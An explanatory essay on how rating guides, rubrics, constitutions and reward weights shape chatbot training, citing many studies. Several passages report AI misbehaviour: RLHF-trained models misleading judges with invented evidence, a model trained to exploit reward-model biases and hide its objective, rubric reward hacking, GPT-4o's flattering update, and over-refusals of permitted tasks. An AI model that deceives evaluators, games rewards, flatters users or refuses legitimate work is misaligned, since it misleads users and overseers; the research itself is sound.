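Some of the clearest evidence on how a guide's wording affects labels comes from work on hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, varying only the instructions.

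| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (with a short definition) | 73% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The short definition didn't help at all. xAI's ten principles for Grok's tutors are more like that definition, and its sample answers with verdicts are more like detailed guidelines. If the result also holds for chatbots, the samples did more than the principles to make tutors' ratings consistent.

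Raters' consistency affects the size of a reward. By the same calculation as for InstructGPT's contractors, about 97% of raters gave the same label under the detailed guidelines, compared with about 84% under the short definition. In the Bradley–Terry formula, those shares give reward gaps of 3.4 and 1.6. A detailed guide could therefore double the gap without changing which answer wins. But the raters in this experiment judged single posts, not pairs of chatbot answers. The agreement rates also don't show whether the detailed guidelines changed the majority's label on any post.

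In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues kept the definitions the same and changed only the layout of the task. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a form for labeling 3,000 tweets. When the questions about hate speech and offensive language appeared on one screen, raters marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. When raters labeled all their tweets for hate speech first and then for offensive language, the figure was 33.5%. A reporter who obtained only the definitions could not see this difference, because it came from the order of the screens.

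A rating form can also change how people score chatbot answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked each answer for a list of errors before scoring it on the same scale. The second group's overall scores tracked almost every type of error more closely.

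The checklist also reversed the order of the two best models. With open instructions, Falcon 40B scored 3.79 and MPT 30B scored 3.76. With the checklist, MPT scored 3.77 and Falcon 3.66. Gaps this small may be chance, but the reversal makes sense if the checklist drew raters' attention to errors, since MPT made fewer errors of most kinds. OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily have to highlight passages and explain their scores, which could similarly draw their attention to whatever the form covers.

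For people who write demonstrations, the examples in a guide may matter more than its rules. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions for 14 datasets of questions crowdworkers wrote to test language models. On average, 73% of the sample questions in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, and about 60% of the questions the workers wrote had the same pattern.

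Some of that overlap comes from the task, since questions about duration often begin with "how long". Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten participants write questions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 38% of their duration questions without examples and 68% with them. For another task, "What is the name" rose from 8% without examples to 32% with them. The sample was tiny, and the participants wrote questions rather than answers. Still, if a guide for safety answers includes three sample refusals that open with an apology, the model may well learn to apologize, even if no rule requires it.

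Newer studies often replace the raters with AI models, which makes it affordable to test how changing the instructions affects the trained model. *AIR* (2025) held the requests and responses fixed, varied how AI annotators scored them, and measured the models trained on the results. It recommends having the annotator score each response separately, without fine-grained guidelines, instead of comparing pairs.

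*AIR* measured how well the trained model performed, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the hate speech experiment, in which Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines made people agree much more. An AI annotator may also need less guidance to be consistent, because every copy starts with the same tendencies. The result doesn't show what a company's human raters would do with a shorter guide.

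A company can also influence labels by choosing who gives them. Coyne notes that OpenAI screened contractors for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers.

Dropping raters after the data is collected can matter just as much. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing preference data. This reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random guessing alone would rarely reverse a majority, and the researchers found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. The new majorities are not necessarily right, though, because a rater can be consistently wrong.

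### From raters' knowledge to labels

Raters who can't tell whether an answer is true have to go by something else. Hosking and colleagues tested whether raters go by how confident the writing sounds. The three researchers had language models answer in a cautious, normal or assertive tone, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and then checked a subset of the answers themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found one in |
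|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. Yet their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay of more than £13 an hour implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers. This fits what raters of Google's chatbots described.

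The researchers' own figures are an imperfect standard because the researchers knew what they were testing and checked only 300 answers for each type of error. Those answers were spread over five styles of writing, so each percentage is probably based on about 60 answers. The experiment also can't separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of time.

Errors that raters miss matter most if the raters would have penalized them. In an earlier part of the study, a factual error lowered an answer's overall score far less than a refusal did. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals more than factual errors.

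*Whose Gold?*, a more recent comparison, found less alarming results, with experts and crowdworkers seldom picking opposite winners. The two results are compatible because two people can prefer the same answer even if only one of them has noticed its mistake. Hosking and colleagues also deliberately made some wrong answers sound confident. Such answers are less common in an ordinary set, at least until training begins to reward confidence.

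Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that last possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They hired 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long stories, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The judges saw outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which.

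Training barely improved the model's accuracy but made its mistakes more convincing. On questions about stories, the share of wrong answers that judges approved rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model was better at inventing evidence for wrong answers about stories. Its programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that judges tended to try.

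However, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* found serious problems in the story model's training. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded. When the critics used a newer model and gave enough of the story to both models, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

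Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since human judges in the earlier study they built on hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics answered that those judges had other help. The critics retested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human judges, so the figures for programs are in doubt but not refuted.

The critique is a persuasive reason not to cite the jump from 41% to 65% as the normal effect of human feedback. But the dispute is still useful for thinking about raters who work outside their expertise. A reward model without the story is in much the same position as a GlobalLogic rater who doesn't know cardiology, since both can assess the argument but not the facts. Once the reward model had the story, training rewarded correct answers. When the critics cut the stories again but kept the newer model, that model learned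 very little, so a lack of facts doesn't always teach a model to mislead.

Neither team tested the effect of expertise itself. Wen and colleagues didn't compare judges of different ability, and their judges only assessed the models. Other people provided the labels used to train the reward models.

### From labels to the model

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout and had it classify new tweets. The copies mostly agreed. On hate speech, pairs of copies scored between 0.75 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the disagreement would have appeared with any two groups of raters.

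The copies were not best at predicting other labels collected with their own forms, as they should have been if they had learned those forms' quirks. Apparently they learned mostly what the five sets of labels had in common, and part of each layout's influence disappeared in training. A change in the labels therefore may not always reach the model.

Larger models may also rely less on patterns in their training examples. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model T5, both very small by today's standards, only on questions that contained the pattern from the instructions. On the six datasets where they tested both sizes, the smaller model scored about 16% lower on questions without the pattern, and the larger one about 8% lower.

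A reward can also affect a model's behavior far beyond the responses that were scored. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on AI-written documents that attributed 52 invented biases to reward models. According to the documents, reward models favor recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and penalize responses that recommend seeing a doctor.

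The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, using demonstrations and reinforcement learning with a simulated reward. They left out the other five, including a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself, but the model started exploiting those as well. It also picked up new biases from a news article in the conversation. After reading that reward models favor blocks of code, it would sometimes put one in an answer about solar panels.

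A copy that was not trained on the documents did this much less. The model had therefore learned a more general rule than 47 separate habits, roughly "do what reward models score highly", and it used its knowledge of reward models to infer which behaviors those were. This supports the view that the actual reward matters more than what a company says it wants. If training rewards some behavior by mistake, the model may also acquire others it associates with the same mistake.

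But the study provides no evidence about contractors, because nobody rated any responses and there was no rating guide. The researchers invented the biases, wrote them into the reward and told the model about them. A real bias could come from a rating guide, hurried raters, a model grader or the statistics used to combine scores, and the experiment gives no reason to suspect one of these more than another.

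Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, got a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they trained the model directly on pairs of responses. One response in each pair exploited many of the biases and the other exploited few. The model again exploited biases they had held out of training. A version trained only to imitate the high-scoring responses generalized worse.

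If that difference also holds in ordinary training, a rule given to people who compare answers could spread further than the same rule given to people who write demonstrations. Whether it does hold is very uncertain, because an AI model scored these responses and the researchers had planted the biases beforehand.

Marks and colleagues also used their model to test whether investigators could discover what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. In one, a single researcher needed only 90 minutes. A fourth team could only send the model questions, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. The researchers had trained the model to hide its objective, so an ordinary chatbot should be easier to investigate. Still, someone who compares a leaked guide with ChatGPT's answers has the same access as the team that failed.

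### From the published text to the model's behavior

If a published specification determined what training rewards, the finished model should usually follow it. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked 16 models from six companies against three texts. They split the texts into 118 statements, such as OpenAI's instruction to be "rationally optimistic", and had GPT-4.1 write 20 test prompts for each. AI judges then decided whether each answer complied.

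Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's 2023 constitution in 84% of cases. GPT-4.1 complied with the Model Spec in 74% of cases according to the main results, although the paper's introduction gives 79%. Gemini 2.0 Flash complied in 64% of cases, but it was tested against 2022 rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, and Google may never have trained Gemini on them.

Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so these rates don't mean that a quarter of GPT-4.1's everyday answers broke the rules. All the models are now old. The Claude models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec better overall than OpenAI's own models did. Anthropic presumably didn't train Claude on its competitor's rules, so a model can follow a text closely even if that text played no part in its training, perhaps because both companies want much the same things.

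Compliance also depends on whether the text gives a clear answer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had AI models write more than 400,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to meet the board wants a paragraph without caveats saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models responded, and three AI judges checked a sample of the responses from five OpenAI models against the full Model Spec.

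All five models failed the check in 0.7% of cases when they responded in similar ways, and in 9.7% when their responses differed most. If five different approaches all break the rules, the rules may not allow any good answer. For example, the Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid giving dangerous information. If a researcher asked for such information, both answering and refusing could violate the Spec.

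Some of the conflicts are debatable. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a violation, partly because models should write a tobacco company's business plan without moralizing under the Spec. But the essay would have to mislead its readers, which a business plan need not do, and accuracy also matters under the Spec.

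The study also gives a rough measure of how much the Spec leaves open. The judges approved all five models' responses to 18% of the requests where those responses differed sharply. In one case, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defense. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. By the judges' reading of the Spec, neither kind of refusal was better, so something else in training must have produced the difference, possibly a rating guide. OpenAI has since rewritten the Spec, so the percentage no longer applies.

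The judges often disagreed about what the Spec required. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen Z slang, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the refusal acceptable, as a polite objection in the user's interest. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation because the Spec lets users transform their own material. Claude flagged problems in 48% of the responses and OpenAI's o3 in 36%. The three judges' kappa was 0.42, about midway between the kappas for people given a short definition of hate speech and people given detailed guidelines, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. With this much disagreement, even a company that trained only on its published text would get different rewards from different graders.

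None of this shows that models are following rating instructions when they depart from the published text. A model could fail a check because a rule is unclear, because the judge is mistaken, or for the reasons OpenAI gives for departures from the Model Spec. Ahmed and colleagues note that when GPT-4o began flattering users in April 2025, against the Model Spec, OpenAI partly blamed an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which need not have involved a contractor's guide.

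Someone with a leaked guide could run a better check by separating the test prompts where the guide and the specification agree from those where they conflict. If the guide had overridden the specification, failures should cluster where the two conflict, and the failing answers should be the ones the guide prefers. If the model fails just as often where they agree, the guide doesn't explain the failures. Even a clear cluster wouldn't prove that the guide caused the failures, because the company might have changed its mind and updated both the guide and some other part of training.

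### A test with two conflicting texts

To find out whether a model follows the published text or the raters' guide when they conflict, researchers would have to train the same model under both. Suppose the published text requires a warning whenever a user asks about gambling, and the guide instructs raters to prefer answers without one. The researchers would write many such conflicts. In half of them, the guide should favor the longer or more cautious answer, so that a general preference for short, relaxed answers isn't mistaken for obedience to the guide. They would also include questions on which only the guide has a rule.

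They would then train four copies of one model on the same requests, with raters assigned to the guide at random.

| | A model grader applies the published text | No grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raters follow the guide | Both texts | Guide only |
| Raters use their own judgment | Published text only | Neither text |

If the influence claim is right, the reward will differ between the two rows. If the gap-filling claim is right, the reward on questions that the published text doesn't cover should follow the guide's rule when both texts are in use, but not when raters use their own judgment. For the override claim to hold, the answer that follows the guide must earn more reward when both texts are in use and directly conflict, even though the published text forbids that answer.

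The researchers should measure the labels, the reward gaps on new questions, and the final model's answers. If the guide changed the labels but not the reward gaps, its effect was lost when the reward model was fitted. If the guide changed both but not the model's answers, the drift penalty or the training algorithm may have blocked the effect.

Testing the effect on labels would be cheap. With 400 independent choices in each group, a shift from 45% to 55% would be statistically significant about 80% of the time. Training the four models would cost more, but researchers could use a small open model.

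The hard part is choosing how much weight to give the raters and the grader. In the earlier poker example, a modest change in the weights reversed the result. Academics could map the weights at which the result starts to follow the guide, but they couldn't tell whether Google's or OpenAI's weights are past that point. A company could run the same test with its real weights, and it already has the raters.

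Several studies have used parts of this design. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned raters and trained models on their labels, but they varied the rating form and used only one text of instructions. *AIR* kept the responses fixed and trained a model on the labels, but it used no human raters. InstructGPT's contractors worked under two conflicting sets of priorities, but OpenAI used one for training and the other only for evaluation.

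Mu and colleagues at OpenAI came closest to testing two standards against each other when they added their grader, based on a newer written policy, to the reward model trained on outdated safety labels. The grader offset some of the old labels' influence, but far from all of it. They didn't vary the instructions behind those labels, so we can't tell how much of the remaining influence came from the old guide and how much from the raters. If they had also randomly assigned raters to the old or new policy, they would have had most of the experiment needed to separate the two.

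## What else enters the reward besides contractors' ratings

OpenAI and Anthropic both train models on written texts, which doesn't require anyone to compare two responses. In the best-documented case of training that rewarded a chatbot for breaking its published rules, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including the use of users' clicks as a reward signal, but did not blame contractors' instructions. If signals such as written texts and users' clicks now determine most of the reward, the leaked guides describe a shrinking part of training.

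### Training on a constitution

Anthropic has trained Claude on a constitution since 2023. TDWI (2026), a publisher for data professionals, describes the basic method, Constitutional AI, in two phases. In the first, the model answers a request, criticizes its answer against the constitution's principles and rewrites it, sometimes several times, and the final version becomes a demonstration. In the second, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a separate model that has learned the constitution picks the better one. These choices replace raters' preference labels, so the formula for the reward gap still applies, with p as the share of comparisons in which the model grader picks answer A.

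Anthropic uses the current constitution more in training than it used the old one. In its January 2026 announcement, Anthropic lists four kinds of training material that Claude uses the constitution to produce: texts that help Claude learn the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. The responses can change the starting model, as contractors' demonstrations do, and the rankings can change the reward.

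Suppose a user describes a mole that has changed shape. One answer only tells him to see a doctor. The other explains which changes are worrying, says his is one of them, and urges him to have it examined this week. A contractor following Surge AI's 2024 rule against medical advice would have to choose the first answer. Claude should choose the second, because the constitution it uses to rank them favors frank advice. If Anthropic trains on Claude's ranking and no contractor sees the pair, Surge's rule does not affect the reward.

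But the constitution doesn't settle every comparison, and the grader still has to pick an answer. If both answers about the mole are equally frank and one is warmer, Claude's choice will reflect habits from its earlier training, which may include contractors' labels. An old rating guide could therefore still influence the result after contractors have stopped using it. Anthropic also writes more specific guidelines for Claude on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, which could settle some of these comparisons before any contractor's guide does.

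### Training on safety policies

OpenAI published its own method in December 2024. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, the text of its safety policies. It works like this:

1. OpenAI trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It takes requests sorted by safety category and puts the relevant policy text in the system prompt. The model writes out its reasoning, with references to the policy, and then an answer.
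3. A reward model that receives the policy text scores the results, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the examples and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. The model therefore learns to recall the policy without having it in front of it.
5. During reinforcement learning, the same reward model, again with the policy text, supplies an additional reward.

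In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take untraceable payments for a porn site so that the police can't find him. The model decodes the request, recalls that the policy forbids helping people evade the police, and refuses. OpenAI reported that its o1 model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The company later built GPT-5's safety training on the same method.

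No contractor writes or ranks the answers in this process, so a leaked safety guide may have no influence on the requests the process covers. Contractors could still be involved in the first step, since helpfulness training often uses ratings. In the last step, OpenAI adds the policy-based reward to whatever else it rewards.

Anthropic now makes training material specifically to help Claude learn its constitution. This makes OpenAI's contrast between its own method and Constitutional AI out of date. OpenAI said that Constitutional AI used the written text only to produce labels, and that the model never learned the text.

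This weakens the gap-filling claim where safety is concerned, but it doesn't much help the case for the published specification either, because the model learned OpenAI's internal policies, not the Model Spec. *STAR-1* (2025), a project to make open reasoning models safer with about a thousand examples, reports that earlier work on the method had not supplied concrete policies. The team therefore wrote its own for eight categories of harm, drawing on the public usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. An outsider who wanted to know exactly which answer OpenAI rewarded would have needed the internal policies rather than the Model Spec or the contractors' instructions.

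### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about their published texts

The companies describe the role of their texts in different terms.

| Text | Stated role in training | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Claude uses it to write training material and rank responses; all other training should be consistent with it | Claude may not always live up to it; some specialized models don't fully fit it |
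| Model Spec, October 2025 edition | OpenAI trains its models to align with its principles | The public version may omit details; models in use don't yet fully reflect it |
| OpenAI's internal safety policies, 2024 | The model learns the text, and a reward model scores answers against it | They cover only safety |

Anthropic's statement about its published text is more informative than OpenAI's because it connects the constitution to a particular step, the ranking of responses. OpenAI wrote that it was training its models to align with the Spec but did not specify how. Graders could apply the Spec directly, or contractors could read it before they rate, as OpenAI intended in 2024. OpenAI also called the public text "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". If that is accurate, OpenAI has no secret policy that contradicts the Spec, but a vendor's guide could still contradict it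 without OpenAI noticing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

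OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a company combines rewards. After fine-tuning, OpenAI runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. OpenAI says that the signals it chooses and the relative weight it gives them shape the final model's behavior.

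The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them alone. They included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, as well as a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together the changes had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check." It added that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In some cases, memory had also made the flattery worse.

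As the poker example showed, changing only the weights can reverse which answer gets the higher reward, so the primary signal could have lost its influence without itself changing.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. Users' preference for agreeable answers had therefore influenced both the reward and the decision to launch. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioral problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

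The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy throughout, but training rewarded it anyway, so the published text was not the working specification for this behavior. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from ordinary users, who had no guide to follow. According to OpenAI's account, anyone who had seen only the Spec and the flattering answers would have been wrong to suspect a contractors' guide that favored warmth.

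In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter first account, OpenAI explains that it starts from the principles in the Model Spec and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach models how to apply them. OpenAI was therefore using its customers' reactions to interpret its own specification, which is the role of rating guides according to the gap-filling claim. OpenAI conceded that in April it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

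The episode's implications for contractors depend on the primary reward signal, which OpenAI's account doesn't identify. It may have been a reward model trained on contractors' preferences. In that case, their ratings had been enforcing the Model Spec's rule against flattery, and the model became sycophantic when OpenAI gave those ratings less weight. Project Lily, whose contractors mark down sycophantic responses, could supply ratings for such a reward model. If the primary signal was instead a grader working from a written text, contractors may have had little to do with the problem or with its absence before April.

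### How a rubric becomes a reward

Training on rubrics moves the human judgment to an earlier point, because someone writes the criteria before the model answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, use the formula

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, wⱼ is that criterion's weight, and k is the number of criteria. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so that requests with long and short rubrics are comparable. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake, which they call pitfalls, got 0.9.

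Suppose a user who takes the blood pressure drug lisinopril asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The rubric and the two answers in the table are invented, but the weights come from the paper.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can harm the kidneys (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about other painkillers (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
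| Uses plain language (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids telling her to stop taking lisinopril (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

The two answers tie, although only A contains the warning she most needs. If the rubric's author adds another optional criterion for sympathy about the sore back, and only B meets it, B wins by 0.69 to 0.59. An engineer who hasn't read the rubric could also make B win by raising the weight of important criteria from 0.7 to 0.8.

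A line in a rubric has a more direct effect than a line in a rating guide. In the poker example, the rule against moralizing mattered only to the extent that raters applied it, whereas the criterion about sympathy needs only a grader that can recognize sympathy. But that criterion affects answers to only one request, so many rubrics have to share a preference for it to spread through the whole model. That could happen if rubric writers have similar tastes, or if they all follow a guide that requires, say, at least one criterion about tone.

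General principles seem to make poor rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list for every request, with criteria such as concision and correct information, and it worked less well than lists written for each request. They attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular request needs and how answers to it tend to fail. Their list was much cruder than the Model Spec or Claude's constitution, but the result suggests why a company with a long published specification might still pay for thousands of short unpublished ones.

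Human experts don't have to write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics from different sources on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians had written the grading criteria. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in different ways and tested them on 1,000 conversations they had held back.

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| A grader's overall score from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
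| Rubrics that an AI model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that an AI model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by an AI model did about as well as those written by physicians, but only when the model had a good reference answer to work from. Expertise therefore still mattered, though it could come from the reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces people's role further. It has several leading AI models each propose criteria, using reference answers where available, and then merges the proposals into one checklist. If companies adopt this method widely, the standard for many answers may come from other models rather than from contractors or a published text.

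A model also doesn't learn every line of a rubric equally well. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a small model on requests for which experts had prepared an average of 7.44 criteria each. The model improved most on style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria about content and facts. Hurried reviewers of contractors' work have a similar bias toward style over content.

The grader can be wrong too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the rubric score as a stand-in for quality, and a model may learn to raise that score without improving its answers. If a weak grader accepts any mention of kidneys as the warning about ibuprofen, explaining the danger doesn't increase the model's reward.

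### Contractors who write the criteria

The companies still buy large numbers of rubrics from people. For *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) spoke to more than 30 workers in this trade. He reports that training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful, except in programming, where a computer can test whether code works. AI companies responded by spending billions of dollars on similar tests for other jobs, paying professionals to write down what good work consists of. (An October 2026 article on the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 is a translation of the same feature, so its evidence dates from March.)

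Mercor is one of the main suppliers. About 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that contractors also apply rubrics by grading a model's attempts at tasks such as a financial memo or a legal brief. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive discussed why AI companies need rubrics more than raw text and why Mercor pays poets $150 an hour.

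One of Dzieza's interviewees, whom he calls Katya, joined hundreds of people on a Mercor project. They invented requests, wrote the ideal response to each, and then wrote a detailed checklist defining that response. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Other workers in the industry grade rubrics, use rubrics to grade answers, or write out the reasoning behind an ideal answer in a chatbot's voice. On some projects, teams of lawyers or consultants invent a company's emails and slide decks so that another team can set a model tasks in that fictional office and write rubrics for them.

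Someone in Katya's position may be writing the standard itself. Suppose a lawyer's rubric for summarizing a rental contract gives two points for mentioning automatic renewal. If a company trains on that rubric, the lawyer has decided that a good summary includes it, a question that neither the Model Spec nor Claude's constitution has to address. Contractors fill gaps more directly this way than under any of the leaked rating guides, because no one but a reviewer has to agree with the lawyer before the criterion takes effect.

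However, it supports a claim about contractors better than one about their instructions. Rubric writers who get little guidance rely on their professional judgment. One of Dzieza's interviewees recalled asking managers for direction and receiving a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the message "Use your judgment." If a vendor gives its rubric writers detailed rules, those rules could shape thousands of rewards at once, and a leaked copy would reveal more about training than most guides for people who compare answers.

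The reward also depends on which requests the client chooses. Some AI companies want rubrics only for requests that their models can't yet handle, so contractors first have to find one that makes the model fail. Training then concentrates on the model's weak points. One worker, who had to write requests for inventory dashboards that a model would get wrong, saw the time allowed for a task fall from eight hours to three and a half. She used Copilot and ChatGPT to help make her requests harder, although vendors ban the use of AI.

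Rubrics, like ratings, have an uncertain purpose. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes contractors' scoring guides as a way to both teach and evaluate models, and compares the work to designing the bar exam. Katya knew her customer only as "the client" and never learned what her project was for.

### Fewer generalists, and an automated rater

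As companies have paid for more specialized work, some have cut back on general rating. xAI dismissed about 500 generalist tutors in September 2025. The tutors' instructions may still matter as much as before, because xAI could give the same ten principles to specialists or to a model grader.

GlobalLogic may have been preparing to automate the rating work it does for Google. In August 2025 it laid off more than 200 of the people who worked on Gemini and AI Overviews, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which draws on an investigation by Wired. Internal documents that Wired saw suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system that could take over their job. SightsIn Plus, a business magazine, reports more cautiously that the company may have been developing tools to automate rating tasks. Some of the workers believed the company was retaliating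 for their complaints about pay and conditions, and others feared that they had been training their replacement. Google responded that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not by Google's parent company.

A company could build an automated rater in two ways. It could give a capable model the current guide to apply, in which case a new guide would change the ratings the same day. Or it could train a model on past ratings, much as it trains a reward model. That model would rate without a guide, using whatever patterns it learned from the old ratings, including rules the company has since dropped.

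Suppose a company withdraws its rule against moralizing. Under the rule, 85% of raters chose the poker answer without the lecture, and without it only 45% do. If four fifths of the ratings used to train the automated rater date from before the change, the pooled share is

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.77

and the reward gap is +1.21, although raters now slightly prefer the lecture. The withdrawn rule still decides the result. The effect could also grow. An automated rater that always picks the answer most raters would have chosen will pick the one without the lecture every time. A later system trained on its labels would learn from unanimous verdicts on a question that had divided the original raters.

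The same thing could happen with the leaked Google guidelines. Ratings from before and after April 2025 follow different rules on repeated slurs, and some ratings from after December 2024 come from people who couldn't skip medical questions they didn't understand. An automated rater trained on all of them would reproduce both the mixture of rules and those people's guesses. In OpenAI's experiment with outdated safety labels, adding a grader with the newer policy removed only part of the old labels' influence, which shows that the risk is practical. If Google uses GlobalLogic's ratings only for measurement, as it maintains, an automated rater would pass the old rules on to Google's evaluations and not directly to Gemini.

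### Which weights are public

Gunjal and colleagues published the weight they gave each kind of criterion, and Han and colleagues at Meta published theirs for helpfulness, safety and users' heart reactions. Meta's figures are the closest thing to public reward weights for a commercial chatbot, but they describe one experiment.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update stresses the importance of relative weighting but gives no weights for the thumbs signal or for the primary signal that the thumbs signal weakened. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how much of Claude's reward comes from rankings under the constitution and how much from people. Google's phrase for Gemini 3 Pro, "human and critic feedback", doesn't indicate which counts for more.

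Some rewards may have no weights to publish. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from rubric training when they gave the grader the whole rubric, with each criterion labeled as essential, important and so on, and had it produce one overall score instead of using their formula. How much each criterion counted was left to the grader and could change from one answer to the next.

Even a full list of the reward signals' weights would not be enough to predict which behavior training will reward. In April 2025, OpenAI knew its own weights and had tested each change separately, but didn't foresee that the combined changes would favor flattery.
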